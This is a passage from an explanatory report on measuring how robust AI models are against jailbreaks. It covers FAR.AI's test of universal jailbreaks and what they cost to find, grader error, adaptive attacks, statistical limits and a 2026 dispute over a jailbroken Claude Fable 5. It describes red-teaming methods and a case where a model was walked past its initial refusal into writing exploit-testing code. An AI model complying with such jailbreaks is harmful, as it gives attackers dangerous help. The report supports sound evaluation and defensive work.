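A regulator cares most about the whole deployment, which covers every attacker over the life of the product. Suppose each campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the product faces 1,000 independent campaigns. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A laboratory can estimate each campaign's chance of success but not how many campaigns the product will face. Campaigns also aren't independent, because one successful attacker can post the method online for everyone else. A good compromise is to test campaigns, report the results for individual requests alongside, and leave the regulator to estimate the number of attackers.

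The grader also has to decide whether an answer would help an attacker, because a jailbroken model may comply but get the science wrong. Gleave described one study in which jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 92%, but more recent work found almost no loss in the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Counting every compliant answer as a failure therefore exaggerates the danger less than it used to.

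### FAR.AI's test of the leading models

The AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 is a good example of testers settling all these questions in advance. Timm and colleagues sorted their 67 building blocks into 23 ways to frame a harmful request, 21 additions that make the framing more persuasive, 17 ways to disguise the content, and 6 follow-up messages. Gleave says that almost none of these techniques work alone. None of the 1,000 random attacks or the red-teamer's 500 used more than one disguise.

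The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that has little use except to cause harm, and half stated a harmful aim. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak to check that the models would normally refuse. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

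Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages. Each attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were run on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 54. This procedure discards few good attacks. If results on different requests are independent, an attack that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

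| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
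| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also worked in three or more domains more often. But ranking the ten pairs of model and domain by success rate gave nearly the same order for both sets of attacks (rank correlation 0.93). Random attacks can therefore show which model or domain is weaker, but not how exposed it is. Even the expert figures may be too low, because one person built all 500 attacks, spread them evenly over the 23 framings and didn't tailor them to any model.

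Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Gleave attributes this partly to companies having started with biology, and partly to dangerous questions being easier to separate from legitimate ones there than in chemistry. If he is right about the first reason, Google and SpaceXAI could probably protect the other domains better than they do.

These counts depend on an automated grader. The grader, a small AI model, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer counted only if it passed on all three. FAR.AI's own red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the grader on 89%. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones overall and a third of those in biology.

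Those misses matter because the pass mark is high. At a miss rate of 23.6%, an attack that actually worked on all 72 requests would score about 55 on average, only one more than it needed. In biology it would score about 48 and not count as universal. The real effect is probably smaller, because the 600 answers deliberately included a large share of failed attacks on the weaker models, and because the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the jailbreaks.

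The grader's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The hand-checked sample included 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the red-teamers judged none of them harmful. This is good evidence that attacks on those models rarely work, but a sample with no harmful answers can't show how often the grader would miss one.

### From test results to a price

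FAR.AI measures robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the total spent on random attacks against each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000 respectively. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that, because its count includes any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found none that was universal in biology for Grok 4.5.

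A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Appendix B of the technical report estimates what it would take to find one. The estimate assumes an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time. They test each attack on 8 requests and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half. They then test each survivor on 103 requests in total and stop at the first attack that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard sample size calculation, chosen so that an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass only about 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% would pass about 80% of the time.

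The estimated cost is the price of one prompt, multiplied by the average number of prompts per attack and the average number of attacks the attacker has to try. Suppose that a prompt costs 10 cents, the first check takes 8 prompts and the second takes 95 more. If one attack in ten passes the first check and one in fifty passes both, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 prompts per attack and tries an average of 50 attacks, which costs $87.50. A final correction raises the estimate if the successful attacks are mostly variations on the same trick, because an attacker is less likely to find a single weakness by chance than one of several different ones.

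When no attack succeeds, this formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues assume about three successes, the most that would be consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound of $14,200. That number depends heavily on how many attacks they ran, and it is the same for every model and domain with no successes, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It should also be compared with the $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 rather than the $58, which makes the gap at least 69 to 139 times, depending on the domain, instead of 245.

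Several of the assumptions affect the dollar figures but have little to do with security. An attacker who wants to be more certain that a jailbreak is reliable needs more test prompts, and the cost rises roughly in proportion. Requiring a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests makes it look cheaper to find, partly because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer prompts. And since the formula uses each company's prices, a company that doubled its prices would appear twice as robust. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption that Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are much better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

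### Static or adaptive attacks

Static attacks are fixed in advance, so they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Every model faces the same attacks, so the comparison is fair, and a company that fails has clearly neglected something other companies fixed. Adaptive attacks need a separate search against each live system, which made them too expensive for FAR.AI's test.

The evidence against relying on static tests is strong. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences marked or repeated the trusted instructions to keep a model on task. Static attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and people in a competition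 found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

The results from Nasr and colleagues mean that a near-zero attack success rate in a static test is very weak evidence of what will happen when someone tries to get around the defence. They don't mean that 90% of attacks on a commercial chatbot would succeed, because the researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power and tested each defence on its own, whereas large companies use several together.

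*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (October 2026) separates how much attackers gain from adapting to a defence, by choosing their attack with it in mind, from how much they gain from a larger query budget. It measures the remaining risk on a scale from 0 to 1. Adapting raised the risk from 0.57 to 0.87 for Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 for Gemma 4, while giving the attacker four times as many trial queries changed these figures by less than 0.04. For a third model, Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 throughout, and adapting helped the attacker only at the largest budget. A standard that allows many queries but forbids adaptation may therefore underestimate the risk for some models.

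The same pattern appears in the strongest commercial models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts based on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. As companies block well-known tricks, static tests find fewer of the remaining weaknesses.

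GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so the two groups may not have tested quite the same system. The results for its successor, GPT-5.6, differed in a similar way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that July. The security firm Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

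Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's team has broken them much faster, perhaps because it has years of experience and works closely with the companies. A standard that specifies only "expert attackers" could mean either kind of expert.

It makes sense to use both kinds of test. Every release can first take a static test, and a model that fails doesn't need the more expensive expert testing. A model that passes should then face a team that can adapt its attacks, within fixed limits on hours and computing. This would reserve the experts for systems where static attacks no longer reveal much.

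### Why a price to break goes out of date

Cost to break puts static attacks, adaptive attacks and human effort on one scale, but it depends on the attacker's tools as much as on the model. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who skips the quick check on 8 requests would spend $719 to $954 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding the check makes the same models 5 to 11 times cheaper to break.

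The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to build one, which could cost far more than the prompts. If somebody released a similar toolkit for free, that expense would disappear even though the models had not changed. The attacks on small open models also reduce the attacker's expense, because an attacker can do the heavy computation on a small model and use the results on a large one.

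A lower bound on the cost of an attack doesn't hold for an attacker with a better method. The $14,200 bound applies only to someone who draws attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection. GPT-5.5 had the same clean result in that test, yet an expert broke it in six hours, which would cost only $3,000 even at $500 an hour. An assessor who treated $14,200 as the minimum for breaking such a model would greatly overestimate that cost.

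Developers are also automating the search. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. Automation helps defenders find weaknesses first, but attackers can automate too. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences have improved.

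Finally, only one person has to pay to find a universal jailbreak. Others can then copy it for almost nothing until the developer notices and blocks it. Gleave expects jailbreaks for the strongest models to become more like "zero-days", secret software flaws that people keep or sell because they are valuable. An attacker might then pay much less than the cost of discovery, or find that nobody will sell. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices.

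A standard can still use cost if it specifies its assumptions and revises them. For example, it could require that two experienced testers find no universal jailbreak in 40 hours each, with $20,000 of computing and any tools publicly available on the test date. These numbers are arbitrary, but two laboratories could at least apply the same rule. The laboratory should report the cheapest successful attack for the type of harm where the model is weakest, because Ehghaghi and colleagues found that costs within one model varied about fivefold between types of harm. Their figures are probably too high, because they didn't include attacks designed to get around a particular defence. When a much cheaper tool appears, the laboratory should repeat the test.

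## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A test that finds no successful attack doesn't show that none exists. If the tester drew the attacks at random from a defined collection, the tester can calculate a statistical upper limit on the share of the collection that would work. Other methods use near misses to estimate failure rates too low to observe. For a few kinds of attack, a mathematical proof can rule out failure.

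### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a share *p* of the attacks in a collection would work, and that a tester draws *n* of them independently at random. Each draw has a 1 − *p* chance of picking an attack that fails, so the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

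*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 random attacks, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate. But their building blocks combine into more than 100 million attacks, so up to about 300,000 could still work, though many of those would probably be variations on a few tricks that a developer could block together. One success in the 1,000 would have raised the limit only to 0.47%.

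The 300,000 figure is only illustrative, because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over 23 ways of framing a request, and some framings may account for many more of the 100 million combinations than others. The 0.3% limit is an average over the framings and applies to attacks spread evenly across them. Each framing was tested with only about 43 attacks. Even though none succeeded, the failure rate for any one framing could still be as high as 6.7%.

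Testing claims about much rarer failures quickly becomes expensive. To show that fewer than one attack in a million works, a tester needs about three million trials without a successful attack. FAR.AI spent about $5 per random attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at that price three million trials would cost $15 million. Even after those trials, up to 100 of the 100 million combinations might still work.

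Researchers on self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the formula the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which by the same formula shows only that its fatality rate was less than about 210 times the human one.

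Those 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive later. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. This is at least as big a problem for a chatbot, because the company can change its filters at any time and attackers adapt their methods to what the filters block.

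### Chosen attacks, missed successes and repeated attempts

The 0.3% limit applies to an attacker who picks techniques at random. FAR.AI's red-teamer succeeded in 77% of attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random attacks, and in 46% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8%. Much of the difference came from the techniques the red-teamer left out. Timm and colleagues found that the red-teamer's favourite techniques all raised the success rate, while several that appeared only in the random attacks made no difference or lowered it. A random sample therefore includes many combinations that no skilled attacker would try.

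If skill helped as much against Claude Fable 5 as it did against Gemini, a limit of 0.3% for random attacks would be compatible with a rate of nearly 8% for expert ones. The red-teamer's 500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 all failed too, which suggests a limit of 0.6%, much tighter than 8%. Strictly, the formula applies only to random draws, and one person's choices aren't random, so the 0.6% covers only the kinds of attacks this person tends to build. It is still more relevant to a real attacker than the 0.3%.

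Grading errors also hide successful attacks. FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of harmful answers, so an attack that really works on 90% of requests would score about 0.9 × 0.764 = 69% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. With 72 requests, it would reach 75% by chance only about 15% of the time, if the misses were independent. The limit for attacks of that strength therefore rises from 0.3% to about 2% (0.3% / 0.15), or two million of the 100 million combinations.

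The miss rate is itself uncertain, because it rests on 246 harmful answers, of which the grader missed 58. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, 29.3%, even an attack that worked every time would score about 71% on average. A laboratory can correct for known errors. If the grader misses a share *m* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

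With *f* at 2.3% and *m* at 23.6%, a measured success rate of 69% corresponds to a true rate of 90%. To catch attacks that really work on 75% of requests, the laboratory would have to set the measured cut-off at about 58%, or 42 of the 72 requests instead of 54. The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on every model and every kind of attack. If the grader makes more errors on one disguise than on others, the test could miss a whole family of jailbreaks, and the problem would not be visible in an average error rate.

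A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. If 100 attempts were independent and each had that chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

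The true average over requests is probably lower than 76%, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If half the requests have a 2.8% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average chance is still 1.4%, but only 47% of requests produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts. If one request in ten has a 14% chance and the rest have none, the figure is 10%. Further attempts add nothing for requests that have already succeeded or can never succeed. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so applying it to the average *p* gives a higher answer than applying it to each request and then averaging. The 76% is an upper bound, provided that the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from them.

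Harmful requests differ widely in how likely a model is to answer them harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. When the model Phi-4 answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.0% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 27.1% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If every request had had a 1% chance of a harmful answer each time, almost certainly all of them would have produced one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied at 1.6% in the single-answer test, but reached 74.0% and 63.9% after 10,000 answers per request.

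Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In Gray Swan's figures from public red-teaming, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. Some probably gave up after a few tries, but far more would have succeeded if everyone had had equal chances. A standard meant to address persistent attackers should have laboratories repeat each request, say 100 times, and report how many requests were answered at least once, because calculating that number from a single-attempt score is unreliable.

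### Forecasting from near misses

A single refusal doesn't show how close the model came to answering. One refused request may have had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer and another a 1 in a billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to forecast failures that a small test hasn't produced. They call a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and estimate it either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers to the same request.

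The next step is to rank the test queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, an estimated one query in about 1,000 will reach the highest probability found, and one in about 100 will reach the tenth highest. Deployment involves many more queries, so the highest elicitation probability there will probably exceed any in the test.

To estimate how much worse, they rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They convert each probability *p* to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*) and write *S*(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, the Gumbel assumption gives a straight line:

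log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores to get *a* and *b*. For a deployment of *n* queries, they find the score at which *S* equals 1/*n* and convert it back into a probability.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose the tenth-worst query in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the worst has 10⁻². Moving from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 then shrinks the size of the exponent from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further factor of ten, to 1.33 for one query in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000. Since 10^(−0.89) is about 0.13, the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 is forecast to succeed about 13% of the time, although no query in the test exceeded 1%.

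Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they forecast misuse at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst query, 72% were that close, and 34% of all these forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

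The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. For that to be consistent with 72% of forecasts landing within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors in percentage points were small, but a standard-setter should expect an occasional forecast to be badly wrong.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

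The largest deployments the researchers simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would cost too much. They also assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source and that attackers didn't adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast fails when a test lacks a rare kind of input. In its experiment, a model guarded a password against prompts, 0.32% of which were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attacks, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line was then fitted only to ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low.

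The forecast was also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labelled "toxic" that users had sent to chatbots, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about each substance from a single instruction, which probably made those queries more alike than real users' prompts, and so easier to forecast.

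Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, and the worst failures also became less severe. But a developer who trains against a forecasting method may improve the forecast without making the system safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking models trained this way with measurements not used in training, and a standard that accepts forecasts should require the same.

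### Estimating rare outputs directly

Testers can also use importance sampling, which means making failures more common on purpose and then correcting for it. If an input *x* would normally turn up with probability *P*(*x*) and the tester picks it with probability *Q*(*x*), each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a failure. If a tester makes a suspicious type of input 1,000 times as common as usual, and 50 of 1,000 draws fail, all of that type, then each failure counts as a thousandth. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.05 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. A red-teamer also picks attacks that are likely to work, but nobody knows the probabilities behind those choices, so the 77% for Grok can't be converted into a rate for the whole collection.

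In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this method with an alternative on three very small language models. They chose single-word outputs that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate.

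The alternative is activation extrapolation, which estimates a failure rate without finding any failures. In one version, the tester records the model's internal state just before it chooses a word, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would produce the rare word. It is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton still consider this approach promising, because importance sampling fails when the tester can't find any input that causes the failure. That case matters most to a standard-setter worried about undiscovered jailbreaks.

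Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often larger models give harmful answers. They altered each model's internal calculations to make it more likely to comply, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from ordinary sampling, with none harmful, would show only that the probability was below 0.6%.

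A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to another. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use 30% of the paraphrased requests to forecast the worst case for the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups included versions of the same requests. Forecasting for entirely new requests would be harder.

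Both groups needed access to the models' weights, which an outside laboratory rarely has for a commercial system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the final group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 prompts.

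Eshra and colleagues tried the method on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they measured excessively long or repetitive answers rather than dangerous ones. Length increases gradually, so it shows whether the search is getting closer. Refusals may all look alike, and a search for harmful answers would then need a grader that detects small steps towards compliance.

Their prompts are also artificial, produced by a formula that turns random numbers into strings of words. Changing the formula changes the estimated probability, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates for real use. But two laboratories can use the same formula to compare models fairly. A standard could use such a method to rank systems but shouldn't convert the result into an expected number of incidents.

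### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing is one way to prove that no small change to an image will alter a large classifier's answer. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly, so most of the classifications stay the same.

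The size of the guarantee follows from the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *z* standard deviations. In the worst case, moving the image a distance *d* lowers the winning probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). That stays above one half, and the answer can't change, as long as *d* is less than the radius

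*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The system has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the zero-failure formula applies again. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, *p* is at least 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.997, at 95% confidence. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ at 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. A million copies that all receive the same answer would increase it only to about 2.3. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes images harder to classify correctly.

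A radius of 1.37 is small. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover every change allowed in the image leaderboard described earlier, where the attacker can shift every colour value by 8 steps out of 255, a distance of up to 1.74 on those small photographs. The classifier may still resist changes beyond the radius, but the proof doesn't show whether it does. The proof also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it was right.

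Similar schemes for text can cover a limited number of inserted or replaced words, but not a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request. A standard that accepts a certificate should therefore require the developer to state the permitted changes, the radius, the confidence level and the share of ordinary inputs that the protected system gets right. It should also require attack tests for anything the certificate doesn't cover.

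### Attack types missing from the sample

None of these methods can estimate the risk from a type of attack missing from the test, such as a technique outside FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. The 0.3% limit also does not apply to the same models working as agents with tools, because FAR.AI tested only direct conversations.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and their methods help a little. If testers record 200 successful attacks and 10 of them each use a technique seen in no other attack, the chance that the next success will use a new technique is about 10 in 200, or 5%. This estimate holds only if the next attack comes from the same process as the first 200. It could be useful in an open competition, where participants keep bringing their own ideas, but it doesn't cover a researcher who discovers something those participants would never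 have thought of.

A standard can at least ensure that the published claim is no broader than the test. Calling a system "99.7% secure" would be wrong, because the test measured only how often the grader counted attacks from one collection as universal jailbreaks. An accurate statement would be closer to this: "The laboratory drew 1,000 attacks at random from version 1.0 of the named collection, and its grader counted none as a universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, the grader would count fewer than 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way. The laboratory has no estimate for attacks outside the collection or for attackers who choose or adapt their methods." The grader's miss rate should appear next to this statement.

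Even careful testers can word a result too broadly. In their appendix on costs, Timm and colleagues write that if a jailbreak exists for a model with no recorded successes, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. Adding "in this collection, by random search" would correct the claim. A standard could require those words wherever such a number appears, along with a list of the attack types the laboratory knowingly left out.

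## Setting the pass mark

A standard-setter can forbid jailbreaks, require resistance to known attacks, require that breaking the system cost at least a certain amount, or limit the harm a jailbreak can enable. Each pass mark gives developers different incentives, and none fully addresses attacks nobody has found yet.

| Pass mark | What it rewards | How a developer can game it | Attacks missing from the tests |
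|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | Refusing anything doubtful | Discourage testers; argue that a finding isn't a jailbreak | Forbids them, but nobody can check |
| Floor of known attacks | Adopting proven defences | Train against the list | Leaves them out |
| Minimum cost to break | Making attacks slower and more expensive | Raise prices; test with poor tools | Assumes none is much cheaper than those tested |
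| Limits by severity | Fixing the most dangerous flaws first | Pick a favourable comparison when scoring | Counts an attack only once somebody finds it |

### No jailbreak at all

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when one reported jailbreak is enough to take a model off the market. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials two days later about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a way of prompting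 Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

The government gave several reasons for the export controls. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) believed the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos 5's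 full hacking abilities. They also complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, even though it knew this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official told Axios that the administration didn't treat other companies' models as threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

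Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, also thought Amazon's findings showed ordinary defensive work, though she was not entirely independent because Anthropic had given her the findings to review. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she says the researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws. The model refused at first, but after several manual steps it produced scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

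The government's technical case is harder to assess. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the Commerce Department's technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

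It is unclear whether the White House ever demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes such a model as one option for ending the dispute, but says that it may be impossible and that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* mentions such a demand in its headline but treats it only as a possibility in the text.

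Security experts replied that no company could meet such a demand. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and Moussouris said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws in code, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company says recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

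There is also a good theoretical reason not to require zero jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't excuse a developer for leaving any particular jailbreak unfixed, however.

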